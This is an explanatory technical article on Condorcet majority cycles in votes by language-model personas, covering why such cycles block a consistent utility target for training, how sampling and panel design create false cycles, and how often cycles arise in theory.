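# Condorcet cycles in majority votes among simulated personas

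## What is a majority cycle, and why does it prevent a utility target?

A majority cycle, or Condorcet cycle, is a chain of options in which each option beats the next by majority vote and the last beats the first. A cycle can occur with as few as three options, when most voters choose A over B, most choose B over C, and most choose C over A. Each voter can still have a consistent ranking, because the cycle appears only when the votes are counted pair by pair. The French mathematician Condorcet described the effect in 1785, and economists and political scientists have studied it in elections and committees ever since.

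The voters can also be simulated. A developer can give a language model a profile (age, job, party and so on), show it two outcomes, and ask which one a person with that profile would choose. An outcome is a short description of a state of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" or "AIs gain the legal right to own property" (both examples are from *Utility Engineering*, by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). A model given a profile in this way is a persona, and the personas whose choices the developer adds up form a persona panel. The developer can then train a second model until its preferences match the panel's.

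Mazeika and colleagues trained a model on the votes of a simulated citizen assembly after finding that language models had political biases and valued human lives unequally. Developers who want to replace such values need a target, and a panel that mirrors the population is a more legitimate source than the taste of whoever runs the training. A simulated panel is also cheap, since personas will answer as many questions as the developer can pay for. Personas may not choose as real people would, but a cycle would be just as much of a problem if they did.

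Majority rule works well for choosing between two outcomes, but problems can arise with three or more. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, for two options, it is the only rule that gives a result for every combination of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and responds in the right direction when voters change their minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains the theorem.

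### What a utility function requires

A utility function gives each outcome x a number U(x), so that U(x) is greater than U(y) exactly when the chooser prefers x to y. A utility target is a set of such numbers that developers train a model's preferences to match. Only the order of the numbers matters for this definition, so 3, 2, 1 represents the same preferences over three outcomes as 100, 5, −2.

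Such numbers exist only if the preferences are complete and transitive. Completeness means that for any two outcomes, the chooser either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that a chooser who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. The ordering of numbers has both properties, so numbers cannot represent preferences that lack either one.

We can treat the whole panel as one chooser by using the majority relation, in which x beats y when more than half of the personas choose x over y. Completeness is easy to satisfy because every vote between two options produces a winner or a tie, but transitivity can fail.

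### A panel of 20 personas

Suppose a panel of 20 personas compares three outcomes. Say A is a new hospital for the city, B a tax cut and C a restored wetland, though nothing depends on the content. The personas hold these rankings:

| Number of personas | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | A | B | C |
| 7 | B | C | A |
| 5 | C | A | B |

The 8 personas in the first row and the 5 in the last put A above B, so A beats B by 13 votes to 7. The personas in the first two rows put B above C, so B beats C 15 to 5. Those in the last two rows put C above A, so C beats A 12 to 8. In the next table, the vote share is the fraction of personas choosing the winner of the pair, and the margin is the winner's votes minus the loser's.

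| Verdict | Votes | Vote share | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 13–7 | 65% | 6 |
| B beats C | 15–5 | 75% | 10 |
| C beats A | 12–8 | 60% | 4 |

The majority's preferences form a cycle even though each persona's preferences are consistent, because a different set of personas makes up the majority in each vote. Each of the three groups is in the majority in two votes and is outvoted in the third, so no persona agrees with all three results.

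No three numbers can reproduce these verdicts. The first requires U(A) > U(B) and the second U(B) > U(C), which together force U(A) > U(C), but the third requires U(C) > U(A). Rescaling the numbers or measuring them more finely doesn't help, because the contradiction is only about their order. Of the six strict orders of three outcomes, the three that appear in the panel match two verdicts and miss one, and the other three match one and miss two. Equal numbers don't help either, because none of the votes was a tie. Any utility target a developer takes from this panel will therefore contradict a preference held by at least 12 of the 20 personas.

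Rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock, and nobody finds this paradoxical. *The Non-Orientable Topology of Condorcet's Paradox* (Livson, Pritam and Prokopenko, 2026) uses this game to distinguish cycles that are merely intransitive from cycles that contradict a requirement of transitivity. The panel's three verdicts are like the rules of the game. All three are true statements about how 20 personas voted, and they lead to a contradiction only when someone requires them to form an ordering.

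### When the verdicts do have a utility function

The argument extends to any finite number of outcomes. Ties aside, a utility function that agrees with every verdict exists exactly when the verdicts contain no cycle.

If there is a cycle, the reasoning above applies with a longer chain, and the first outcome's number would have to exceed itself. If there is no cycle, we can start at any outcome and keep moving to one that beats it. We can never return to an earlier outcome, because that would complete a cycle, and the set is finite, so we must eventually reach an outcome that nothing beats. We give that outcome the highest number, set it aside, and repeat with the rest, using a lower number each time. Each outcome then has a lower number than anything that beats it.

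Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove the same equivalence for reward models, the scoring functions that developers commonly fit to human judgements when they train a language model. Their definition requires only that the majority's choice get the higher score; the gap between the scores need not depend on the size of the majority. Even under this weak requirement, no scoring function can agree with all the majority verdicts if they contain a cycle, so a developer cannot solve the problem by changing the scoring formula. Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning*, object on similar grounds to leaderboards of AI agents, which usually rely on scores even though the people judging the agents disagree.

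A panel with an even number of personas can produce ties. Suppose A and B tie 10–10, B and C tie 10–10, and A beats C 11–9. There is no cycle of strict wins, and giving A, B and C utilities of 3, 2 and 1 is consistent with the only win. But if a tie has to mean equal utility, all three utilities must be equal, which contradicts A's win over C. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2026) uses this stricter reading. Its condition, weak stochastic transitivity, requires that whenever A gets at least half the choices against B, and B gets at least half against C, A gets at least half against C. The paper applies this condition to the choice probabilities of single models, but the algebra is the same for vote shares.

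If there are no ties, any majority cycle contains a cyclic triad, which is a majority cycle of just three outcomes. Liu and colleagues include this among their results. Suppose that in a longer cycle W beats X, X beats Y, and the chain eventually comes back to W. If Y beats W, then W, X and Y are a cyclic triad. If W beats Y, dropping X leaves a cycle with one outcome fewer, and repeating the step must end in a triad. A developer can therefore test a panel's verdicts for cycles by checking every triad, of which 100 outcomes have 161,700. With ties, this test can miss cycles, because four outcomes can form a cycle while both pairs of non-neighbouring outcomes tie, and then no triad is cyclic.

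### How strong a cycle can be

A cycle cannot consist of three landslides. Consider a persona with a transitive ranking and the three verdicts "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". The persona cannot agree with all three, since its own ranking would then be a cycle. So it agrees with two at most. Adding up over the panel and dividing by the number of personas gives

share(A over B) + share(B over C) + share(C over A) ≤ 2.

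The vote shares of the three verdicts in a cyclic triad sum to at most 200%, so the weakest share is at most 2/3. In the 20-persona example, the shares are 65%, 75% and 60%, which sum to the maximum of 200% because every persona agrees with exactly two of the verdicts. All three shares can reach 2/3 only if the panel divides equally among the three rankings. Twenty personas cannot divide equally, and the closest they can come is 14, 13 and 13 votes for the three verdicts.

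The three shares must also sum to at least 1, because a persona that disagreed with all three verdicts would have a cycle in the opposite direction, which no transitive persona can have. Hess, Daly and Batley (2018), in *Revisiting consistency with random utility maximisation*, state the two bounds together as the triangle inequalities. They report that, with up to five options, a set of pairwise choice shares can come from a population of utility maximisers with differing tastes if and only if every triad satisfies these inequalities. A majority cycle can therefore arise even when each member of the panel has its own utility function.

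Condorcet seems to have known the limit. In a passage translated by Barnett in *The French Connection*, he says that contradictory results cannot arise if one accepts only propositions with "a plurality of one third". If he meant a margin of one third of the voters, that is a vote of 2/3 to 1/3, the same threshold except when the voters split exactly evenly three ways.

The limit applies only to the weakest verdict, so a lopsided vote can still be part of a cycle. If the groups in the example are 9, 9 and 2 instead of 8, 7 and 5, B beats C by 18 to 2, but A still beats B and C still beats A, by 11 to 9 each. The limit is higher for longer cycles. In a cycle of four outcomes, a transitive persona can agree with three of the four verdicts, so the weakest share can reach 3/4.

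All of this assumes that each persona's preferences are transitive, which isn't guaranteed when a language model answers each pair as a separate question. Vote shares can show that some personas are intransitive. Suppose 90% of a panel chooses A over B, 90% chooses B over C, and only 60% chooses A over C. The majority ranks A over B over C, so a utility function can represent its verdicts. But the shares for A over B, B over C and C over A are 90%, 90% and 40%, which sum to more than 200%, so some personas must have answered in circles. As Song and colleagues point out, transitive personas and transitive majority verdicts don't imply each other. The 20-persona panel is the opposite case, with transitive personas and a majority cycle.

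### Cycles at the top and cycles lower down

A Condorcet winner is an outcome that beats every other outcome by majority. The 20-persona panel has none, because A loses to C, B loses to A and C loses to B. If the developer adds a fourth outcome D that all 20 personas rank first, D beats each of the others 20–0 and is the Condorcet winner, but the cycle among A, B and C remains. This can also happen with narrow majorities. Liu and colleagues construct a case in which one response beats three others with shares of 51% to 53%, while those three form a cycle with shares of 51% to 54%.

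The lower cycle is harmless in an election because voters need only one winner, and they have one. Some ways of training a language model are similar. Liu and colleagues analyse a method in which two models play a game, each trained to produce the response a majority will prefer. They prove that the game's only solution is the Condorcet winner whenever one exists, regardless of majority preferences among the other responses.

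A utility target is different because it scores every outcome. The trained model will eventually have to choose between A and C when D is not available, so the target must rank one above the other. If there is a cycle anywhere in the set, even among outcomes that nobody likes, the target must rank at least one pair against the majority's preference, and the model may face that pair. A developer who finds a Condorcet winner therefore still has to check the remaining outcomes for cycles.

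### From Llull to Arrow

Pairwise voting is much older than the knowledge that it can produce cycles. The Majorcan theologian Ramon Llull proposed it for church elections in the thirteenth century, with a table for comparing every candidate against every other. His later scheme of 1299 skips some comparisons and so could not reveal a cycle. McLean, Lorrey and Colomer infer from this, in *Social Choice in Medieval Europe*, that he never discovered one. Condorcet did, and his first example, in Barnett's translation, has 60 voters, who prefer A to B by 33 to 27, B to C by 42 to 18 and C to A by 35 to 25.

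Kenneth Arrow, an American economist, generalized the puzzle into a theorem in 1951. He asked which procedures can turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into a collective ordering. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) lists his three further conditions: the procedure must respect unanimous preferences, must not hand the decision to one person, and must order any two options using only the voters' preferences between those two. No procedure meets all three conditions and always produces an ordering. Majority voting meets the three conditions but sometimes produces a cycle. A rule that always produces a utility target from a persona panel must therefore break at least one of them. If it respects unanimity and has no dictator, then whether A scores above B will sometimes depend on where the personas rank C.

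## How are persona votes collected, and which cycles are only sampling noise?

In the 20-persona example, the same personas vote on every pair, so the three verdicts describe one group of voters. Developers don't always collect votes this way, so the meaning of a cycle in their data depends on which personas voted on each pair and how many votes decided it.

### The simulated citizen assembly

Mazeika and colleagues described their simulated citizen assembly in February 2025. They started with 373 outcomes, which form 69,378 pairs, and turned a sample of these pairs into 12,746 questions. For each question they drew six citizen profiles from the US Census Bureau's 2023 American Community Survey. A profile gives a person's age, gender, ethnicity, occupation, household income, marital status and state. The survey doesn't ask about party, so they labelled each profile Democrat or Republican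 at random, with equal chances.

Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight language model from Meta, played all the personas. It was instructed to answer with the biases and beliefs that fit each persona's profile, to avoid far-left views when playing a Democrat, and to avoid moderate views when playing a Republican. Each persona chose one of two outcomes, and the fraction choosing an outcome became that outcome's vote share. With six personas, a vote share can take only seven values.

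They then trained a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 10,196 of the questions and kept 2,550 for testing. If a fraction p of the personas chose x over y, the training loss for that question is

−p log P(x) − (1 − p) log P(y),

where P(x) and P(y) are the model's probabilities of answering x and y. The loss is lowest when P(x) equals p, so the model learns to choose x as often as the personas did. A second term penalises changes in the model's internal activations on ordinary text, to preserve its general abilities. On the test questions, the model agreed with the personas' majority 73.2% of the time before training and 90.6% after.

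This procedure does not make the targets consistent with one another. Mazeika and colleagues fit utilities when they measure a model's preferences, but they train the model directly on the vote shares, so any cycle in the votes stays in the targets. A model that perfectly learned the 20-persona panel's vote shares would have the same cycle in its own preferences.

Assigning party at random removes the real link between party and characteristics such as age or state. It also means that if every Democrat chooses x and every Republican chooses y, the expected vote share is 50%, and the majority depends only on which label came up more often among the six profiles. The label may also affect answers unrelated to politics. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) warns that changing one attribute of a persona can shift its choices on other attributes that the prompt leaves unspecified.

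Later studies reuse parts of the design. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeats the method for measuring utilities, but on single models without personas. It presents every sampled pair in both orders and counts an unreadable answer as half a vote for each option. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) also trains on the fraction of annotators who prefer each response, but produces an ensemble of reward models instead of one. An ensemble can represent a cycle without contradiction. For example, three reward models, one for each ranking in the 20-persona panel, would reproduce the panel's vote shares exactly if they were weighted 40%, 35% and 25%.

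Members of a real citizens' assembly also talk to each other before they vote, but Mazeika and colleagues' personas don't. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) adds the debate and compares the result with a real deliberative poll. It finds that three properties are separate: looking like a deliberation, matching the population's views, and having participants change their minds because of each other. Adding a debate therefore doesn't guarantee more representative votes.

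### What six votes per pair can show

The 12,746 questions cover about 18% of the pairs. Checking a triad for a cycle requires votes on all three of its pairs. If the pairs were a random sample, about 0.6% of triads (0.18 cubed) would have all three, or roughly 53,000 out of 8.6 million. The number is lower if some questions repeat a pair with the outcomes in the other order. A sample of this size is enough to estimate how common cycles are, but far too small to establish that the target has none.

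When Mazeika and colleagues measure a single model's utilities, they choose pairs adaptively, concentrating on those whose estimated utilities are close because these answers are the most informative. In a persona panel, the same strategy would favor pairs where a few votes can reverse the majority, so the complete triads would contain more cycles than a random sample.

Each question gets six new profiles, so the three verdicts in a triad come from 18 personas. The 2/3 limit on a cycle's weakest vote share requires the same personas to vote on all three pairs, so it doesn't hold in these samples, and all three verdicts can be 6–0. The limit still applies to the population of profiles if each persona is transitive, so the shares in very large samples would stay within it. But three shares from six-vote samples can sum to more than 200% even if no persona answered in circles.

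An even number of voters can also produce ties. A 3–3 vote causes no problem in training, where it gives a target of 50%, but it has no majority to compare with the trained model's answer. Mazeika and colleagues do not specify how they label tied questions.

### How often chance alone produces a cycle

If the developer treats 20 particular personas as the whole electorate, a cycle in their majority votes involves no sampling error. Sampling error matters when the personas represent a larger population, such as everyone in the census data, because their votes can then form a cycle that the population's votes don't.

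Suppose that 60% of the population prefers A to B, 60% prefers B to C, and 60% prefers A to C. There is no cycle, and the correct order is A, B, C. If six fresh personas vote on each pair, the binomial distribution gives a verdict that is right 54% of the time, tied 28% and wrong 18%. If a coin flip settles ties, a verdict is right with probability q = 0.54 + 0.14 = 0.68.

Three verdicts can come out in eight ways, and two of these are cycles. In one, "A over B" and "B over C" are right and "A over C" is wrong, which has probability q²(1 − q). In the other, "A over B" and "B over C" are wrong and "A over C" is right, with probability q(1 − q)². Adding them gives

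q²(1 − q) + q(1 − q)² = q(1 − q).

With q = 0.68, the chance of a false cycle is about 22%. Coin flips (q = 0.5) would give 25%, so at this vote share six personas per pair do barely better. With 101 personas per pair, q rises to 0.98 and the chance falls to about 2%.

The next table gives the chance of a false cyclic triad for other vote shares and numbers of voters, when new personas vote on each pair and a coin flip breaks ties.

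| Voters per pair | All true shares 50% | 55% | 60% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 25% | 24% | 22% | 9% |
| 20 | 25% | 22% | 15% | 1% |
| 101 | 25% | 13% | 2% | under 0.1% |

Adding voters helps only if a majority of the population prefers one option to the other. Suppose every Democrat ranks A>B>C, every Republican ranks C>B>A, and personas are equally likely to belong to either party. The population is then split 50-50 on all three pairs. If a fresh sample of personas votes on each pair, a quarter of such triads will look cyclic however large the samples are, even though every persona's ranking is consistent.

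Five personas would have been as accurate as six, with no ties. A sixth vote can change the result only when it turns a 3–2 vote into a tie and the coin flip then goes against the original majority. This corrects a wrong verdict exactly as often as it overturns a right one.

The formula assumes that all three pairs are equally close. In many triads, A beats C by a wider margin than it beats B, because the difference between A and C combines the differences between A and B and between B and C. If 70% of the population prefers A to C, and 60% still prefers A to B and B to C, six voters per pair produce a false cycle 16% of the time. The 22% figure is therefore more useful as a caution about close triads than as an estimate for a whole set of outcomes.

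Small samples also miss real cycles. If the population's vote shares matched those in the 20-persona example, six new personas per pair would reproduce the cycle only 47% of the time, compared with 98% for 101 personas per pair. When real cycles are rare, a cycle observed in a small sample is therefore weak evidence of a real one. If 5% of triads had a real cycle of this strength and the rest had true shares of 60%, about nine in ten cycles observed with six voters per pair would be false.

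The training result gives some idea of how close the assembly's votes were. No model can predict which six profiles were drawn for a test question, so, apart from luck, a model can't agree with the majority labels more often than those labels match the population's majority. The model's agreement was 90.6%, so the labels must have matched the population's majority at least about that often. If all pairs were equally close and a coin settled the ties, about 76% or more of the population must have favored the majority's choice in each pair. Sampling noise would then make at most 8.5% of the complete triads cyclic, or roughly 4,500 of the 53,000. A mixture of near-unanimous and evenly split pairs could give the same agreement, and the false cycles would then be concentrated in the evenly split pairs.

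Simulated voters may also agree with each other more than people do. *CrowdLLM* (2025) reports that in earlier studies, votes generated by language models went to a few options and many others got none. Such a panel would have more lopsided vote shares than the public, so it would produce fewer chance cycles, but it might also miss real cycles that come from disagreement among people.

### Fresh personas, a fixed panel or full rankings

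A developer can avoid many false cycles by having the same personas vote on every pair. Suppose 20% of a population ranks A>B>C and the rest are spread evenly over all six possible rankings. The true share for each pair is then 60%, as before. A false cycle appears 22% of the time with five fresh personas for each pair, and 6% with one panel of five voting on all three pairs. Each persona's three votes have to fit a ranking, which rules out many of the combinations that produce a cycle.

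Each individual verdict is still wrong 32% of the time, but the errors now usually lead to a wrong order instead of a cycle. In *On the (Sample) Condorcet Efficiency of Majority Rule*, Regenwetter, Adams and Grofman (2002) found from election surveys that wrong orders are also more common than cycles in samples of real voters. So a small panel without cycles may still give the developer the wrong target.

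Keeping the panel fixed also makes results easier to compare. *Beyond a Single Judge* (2026), which uses personas to evaluate user interfaces generated by language models, has the same panel judge every model's answer to a given request. Otherwise, an apparent difference between two models might only reflect a difference between their judges. Similarly, outcome A's lead over B and B's lead over C are hard to compare if different personas voted on each pair.

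The third option is to obtain a full ranking from each persona. This can take far fewer comparisons than asking about every pair, because a sorting procedure skips questions whose answers follow from earlier ones. Sorting 373 outcomes takes roughly 2,700 comparisons per persona instead of 69,378. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) uses a similar shortcut to find a voter's least favourite option. The voter compares two options, then compares the loser with the next one, and so on through the list. Such shortcuts assume that the voter's preferences are transitive, so they skip the comparisons that could reveal intransitive ones.

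| Design | Does the 2/3 limit hold in the sample? | Can a persona's own cycles be seen? | False cycles in the five-persona example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh personas for each pair | No | No | 22% |
| One panel, all pairs | Yes, if every persona is transitive | Yes | 6% |
| One panel, full rankings | Yes | No | 6% |

A fixed panel voting on all pairs is the best of the three for a developer who wants to know where a cycle comes from, but the number of votes it needs limits how many outcomes it can cover. Mazeika and colleagues collected 76,476 votes. With that many, six personas could vote on every pair of 160 outcomes, or 101 personas could vote on every pair of 39. The larger panel would be better for finding out whether particular cycles are real, but it would leave far fewer outcomes in the target, and the trained model would have to generalise to everything else.

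### Testing whether a cycle is real

With a fixed panel, the developer can estimate sampling error by drawing personas from it at random, with replacement, until there are as many as before, and then recounting every pair. Repeating this several thousand times shows how often the cycle reappears. Each persona's votes must stay together, because resampling individual votes would treat the panel as if different personas had voted on each pair. Regenwetter and colleagues used this method on surveys of American, French and German voters, with 10,000 draws for each sample size.

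For the 20-persona panel, the chance that the cycle survives resampling can be calculated without a simulation. The cycle survives if none of the three groups reaches 10 members in the new sample, which happens 62% of the time. A group of 10 would force a tie, and the ranking of a group of 11 or more would become the majority ranking. Ties break the cycle in another 20% of samples, and the majority has an ordinary ranking in the remaining 18%. The cycle does exist among these 20 personas, but it is only weak evidence about the population they came from. If 200 personas voted in the same proportions, the cycle would recur in more than 99% of samples.

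Resampling one cycle at a time is misleading when there are many to choose from, because some of the thousands of triads in a large set of outcomes will form cycles with large margins by chance. The developer also needs to compare the total number of cyclic triads with the number that sampling would produce from a population without cycles.

*Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (Singh and Davidov, 2026) develops tests for a whole set of comparisons at once. The null hypothesis is that each outcome has a score and that the average result of comparing two outcomes equals the difference between their scores, so the differences around any triad must sum to zero. The tests find the best-fitting scores, then add up the squared gaps between the fitted differences and the observed averages. In simulations, the tests detect violations far more often than Kendall and Smith's classical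 1940 test. The paper mainly covers numerical results, such as score differences in sport, and discusses an extension to binary choices.

Singh and Davidov prove that these tests can detect a violation only if the compared pairs include all three sides of an inconsistent triad. In a sparse design like the citizen assembly's, any such test would depend on the 0.6% of triads that are complete. A significant result also doesn't establish a majority cycle, because the tests check whether the leads around each triad sum to zero, which is a much stricter condition than transitivity. In the earlier example, 90% choose A over B, 90% choose B over C and 60% choose A over C, so there is no cycle. But measured from 50%, the leads around the triad are 40, 40 and −10 points, which sum to 70.

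Some false cycles come from position bias rather than sampling noise, so adding personas won't remove them. Mazeika and colleagues found that models with no preference between two outcomes often pick the same letter every time, whichever outcome it stands for. GPT-4o tended towards "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet towards "B". If every persona in a panel did this, an outcome that none of them preferred could win unanimously because it was listed first. If the whole panel saw each pair in the same randomly chosen order, a quarter of the triads made up of such pairs would be cyclic, whatever the panel's size. Asking each question in both orders turns these votes into a tie, which is the correct result.

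Developers also need to repeat questions to find out whether a persona is itself intransitive, because random variation in a language model's answers can produce an apparent cycle. The formula q(1 − q) applies here too, with q now the chance that the persona's answer matches its usual preference. A persona with a consistent ranking and q = 0.8 on each pair will show a cycle 16% of the time if the developer asks about each pair once. Taking the majority of five answers per pair reduces this to about 5%. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) addresses the same problem in economic games by estimating a persona's preferences together with its imprecision and lapses.

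After identifying the personas whose individual cycles persist, the developer recounts the majorities without them. If the majority cycle remains, disagreement among consistent personas is enough to explain it, as in the 20-persona example. If it disappears, it depended on personas who contradict themselves, and there is less reason to treat it as a collective preference that a target should respect.

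### Inconsistency within a single model

One language model usually plays every persona, and that model can be inconsistent even without a profile. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, studied this in seven open-weight models. They gave each model four tasks with 50 items each: choosing the funnier joke, the larger US city, the isotope with the longer half-life, and the person a runaway car should hit. The last task uses dilemmas from the Moral Machine, a large online experiment on self-driving cars. Each model compared every pair of items, labeled with random letters, in both orders and with four versions of the prompt.

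The researchers asked whether noise around a single ranking could explain the inconsistencies. If each item has a score, and the model adds the same kind of random noise to every score before choosing the higher one, its choices must satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. This means that if the model chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, it must choose A over C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. The researchers measured how far the A-over-C rate falls below that minimum, averaged over all triads. If the model chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% and A over C 60%, the shortfall is 30 percentage points.

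Some shortfall will appear by chance. To estimate how much, they computed each item's average win rate against the others and fitted a curve that predicts the result of each comparison from the gap between the two win rates. The curve can have any shape as long as a larger gap never lowers the predicted chance of winning. They then simulated 1,000 data sets from these predictions and compared the shortfall in each with the shortfall in the real data. They adapted the approach from *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (Singh and Davidov, 2024), which separates preferences into a transitive part and a cyclic part.

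The real shortfall was significantly larger than the simulated ones for nearly every combination of model and task. In one case, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred sacrificing the old woman to sacrificing the athlete. Differences between prompts could not account for the excess, which was significant at the 5% level every time Chawla and colleagues repeated the test separately for each prompt and order. The median excess ranged from 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations to 9 points for OLMo 3 7B on the Moral Machine.

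These results rule out less than the paper claims. Strong stochastic transitivity is stricter than the absence of cycles, as the 90–90–60 case shows, so the excess is not a count of cycles. Random-utility models are guaranteed to satisfy the condition only if the noise is the same for every item, although the paper states that all of them satisfy it. The Thurstonian model that Mazeika and colleagues use lets some outcomes have noisier utilities than others, so it can violate the condition while still ranking all outcomes consistently.

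Chawla and colleagues propose that a model contains several rankings and uses one of them each time it answers. In their mixture model, ranking k has weight π_k and gives item i a score θ_ik. The chance of choosing i over j under that ranking is

α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) · 1/(1 + e^−(θ_ik − θ_jk)),

where α_k is the chance that the model picks at random. The remaining term is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of winning is a logistic function of the difference in scores. Averaging over the rankings by weight gives the overall chance. This is how a majority cycle arises, with rankings inside one model in place of voters. A model that used the three rankings of the 20-persona panel 40%, 35% and 25% of the time, without noise, would reproduce the panel's vote shares exactly.

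The fitted number of rankings varied from one to almost five, the maximum allowed. Rankings are counted by weight, so one with little weight adds little. On the Moral Machine, the number was 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B, 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, and 2.6 for human answers. The most common human ranking, with 59% of the weight, protected children and pregnant women, while another, with 26%, protected doctors and executives at their expense. Multiple rankings also appeared in factual tasks. DeepSeek-R1 placed Denver, the 19th largest of the 50 cities, third in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. A cycle can therefore come from confusion about facts as well as conflicting values.

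Chawla and colleagues checked whether the extra rankings were just fitting noise by holding out a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicting their results. In most cases, the mixture predicted at least as well as a single ranking, with the largest gains on half-lives and the Moral Machine. In tests on artificial data with known rankings, the method recovered up to four rankings well but was less reliable with five.

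But the mixture doesn't explain all the inconsistency that the first test found. For Gemma 3 12B, the method found only one ranking on jokes, cities and half-lives, yet all three showed significant excess inconsistency. OLMo 3 7B had one of the largest excesses in the study on half-lives, about 8 percentage points, and again the method found a single ranking. Something else must cause the excess in these cases. One candidate mentioned in the paper is noise that is correlated across comparisons, which the method can't distinguish from multiple rankings.

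Vote shares alone don't show whether a persona panel's disagreement comes from the profiles or from the model playing them. *Beyond a Single Judge* makes the related point that calling one model repeatedly reduces the variance of its answers but doesn't make them represent more kinds of people. A developer can test whether the profiles matter by repeating the vote with an empty profile, using as many calls as there were personas. If the 20-persona panel's results were roughly the same without profiles, the cycle would come from the voting model, and there would be no reason to attribute it to the population.

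## How often should cycles arise in theory?

The chance of a majority cycle depends on which rankings the personas hold and in what proportions. Theorists usually start from the impartial culture model, in which each persona picks its ranking independently and every possible ranking is equally likely. The model allows exact calculations and describes a panel whose members have no tastes in common. No real panel behaves like this, because people share some preferences. For example, almost everyone prefers a pay rise to a pay cut.

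### Three outcomes

Three outcomes can be ranked in six ways, so there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 equally likely combinations of rankings for three personas. In one possible cycle, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Each of these verdicts needs at least two of the three votes, so the cycle needs at least six votes in total. A persona can agree with at most two of the verdicts, so each must agree with exactly two, and no two personas can disagree with the same verdict. The three must therefore hold the rankings A>B>C, B>C>A and C>A>B, one each, which can happen in six ways. The opposite cycle can also happen in six ways, so the chance of a cycle is 12/216, or 1/18, about 5.6%.

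The same kind of count gives 6.9% for five personas, and the figure keeps rising towards a limit. In a large panel, the vote totals for the three verdicts are close to Gaussian, each centred on half the panel. They are also negatively correlated. A persona agrees with both "A over B" and "B over C" only if it ranks A>B>C, which has probability 1/6, compared with 1/4 for two independent coin flips. The covariance is 1/6 − 1/4 = −1/12 and the variance of a single vote is 1/4, so the correlation is −1/3. Three centred Gaussian variables with a common correlation ρ are all positive with probability 1/8 + 3 arcsin(ρ)/(4π). Doubling this to allow for both directions gives

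1/4 − (3/(2π)) arcsin(1/3) ≈ 8.8%.

Caizergues, Durand and colleagues (2025) trace explicit formulas for the three-outcome case back to Guilbaud in 1952 in *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates*. If the three pairwise majorities were independent coin flips, cycles would arise 25% of the time. They arise about two thirds less often because each individual ranking is consistent.

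Panels with an even number of personas produce fewer strict cycles, because a tie on any of the three pairs rules one out. Under impartial culture, the probability of a strict cycle is about 2.5% with 20 personas and about 8.4% with 21. Ties also make Condorcet winners rarer. Caizergues and colleagues found that the probability of a Condorcet winner is close to its limit for odd panels but well below it for even ones.

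### More outcomes

With more outcomes, a Condorcet winner has more rivals to beat. The limit for a large panel and n outcomes has a compact formula, which Caizergues and colleagues credit to Robert May (1971) for a single outcome. Multiplying by n gives the chance that any Condorcet winner exists:

(n/√π) ∫ e^(−u²) (1 − Φ(u))^(n−1) du,

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian and the integral runs over all real u.

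To derive this formula, suppose each persona gives every outcome a random score and ranks the lowest score first. The variable u measures how high one outcome's scores are across the panel. For a given u, the outcome's contests against different rivals are independent, and it wins each with probability 1 − Φ(u). It therefore beats all n − 1 rivals with probability (1 − Φ(u))ⁿ⁻¹, which the integral averages over u. The factor n appears because any of the n outcomes could win, and no two can both win.

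The chance that there is no Condorcet winner is 8.8% for three outcomes, 25% for five, 49% for ten and 84% for fifty. It is 97% for 373 outcomes, the number in Mazeika and colleagues' study.

Small panels are somewhat more likely to have a Condorcet winner. In *On the probability of a Condorcet winner*, Sauermann (2022) found how fast the chance of a winner falls as the number of outcomes, n, grows while the number of personas stays fixed and odd. With three personas, the chance is about 2.78/√n, or 14% for 373 outcomes. It falls in proportion to n^(−2/3) with five personas and n^(−3/4) with seven, and the exponent approaches −1 as the panel grows.

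In 1974 Kelly conjectured that adding voters or options always makes a Condorcet winner less likely. Kim and Shin (2026) proved this for odd panels in *Kelly's Conjectures on Condorcet Winner Probabilities for Odd Electorates*. The chance of a Condorcet winner strictly falls with every two personas added, if there are at least three outcomes, and with every outcome added, if there are at least three personas. So if the rankings are random, any odd panel of three or more personas ranking 373 outcomes has between a 2.8% and 14% chance of producing a Condorcet winner, and a developer can't solve the problem by adding personas.

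Pittel (2025), in *On likelihood of a Condorcet winner*, proved that the chance of a Condorcet winner tends to zero as the numbers of personas and outcomes grow together, provided the number of personas is much larger than n⁴, where n is the number of outcomes. For 373 outcomes, n⁴ is 19 billion. Kim and Shin's result makes this condition unnecessary for odd numbers of personas, because the chance is never higher than it is for three personas, and that already tends to zero as the number of outcomes grows.

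### The share of cyclic triads and the chance of any cycle

Cycles can also occur among the options that lose to a Condorcet winner, so having at least one cycle is more likely than having no winner. Columbu, De Martino and Giansanti (2007), in *Nature and statistics of majority rankings in a dynamical model*, simulated panels of 1,001 random rankings of five outcomes. The majorities formed a complete ranking in about 54% of the panels. The other 46% had a cycle, although only 25% would have lacked a Condorcet winner.

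Under impartial culture, any three outcomes have the same chance of forming a cycle however many others are in the set. The expected share of triads that are cyclic, which neither figure above measures, therefore stays at 8.8% for a large panel. Five outcomes have ten triads, so a set of five is more likely to contain at least one cycle than a set of three.

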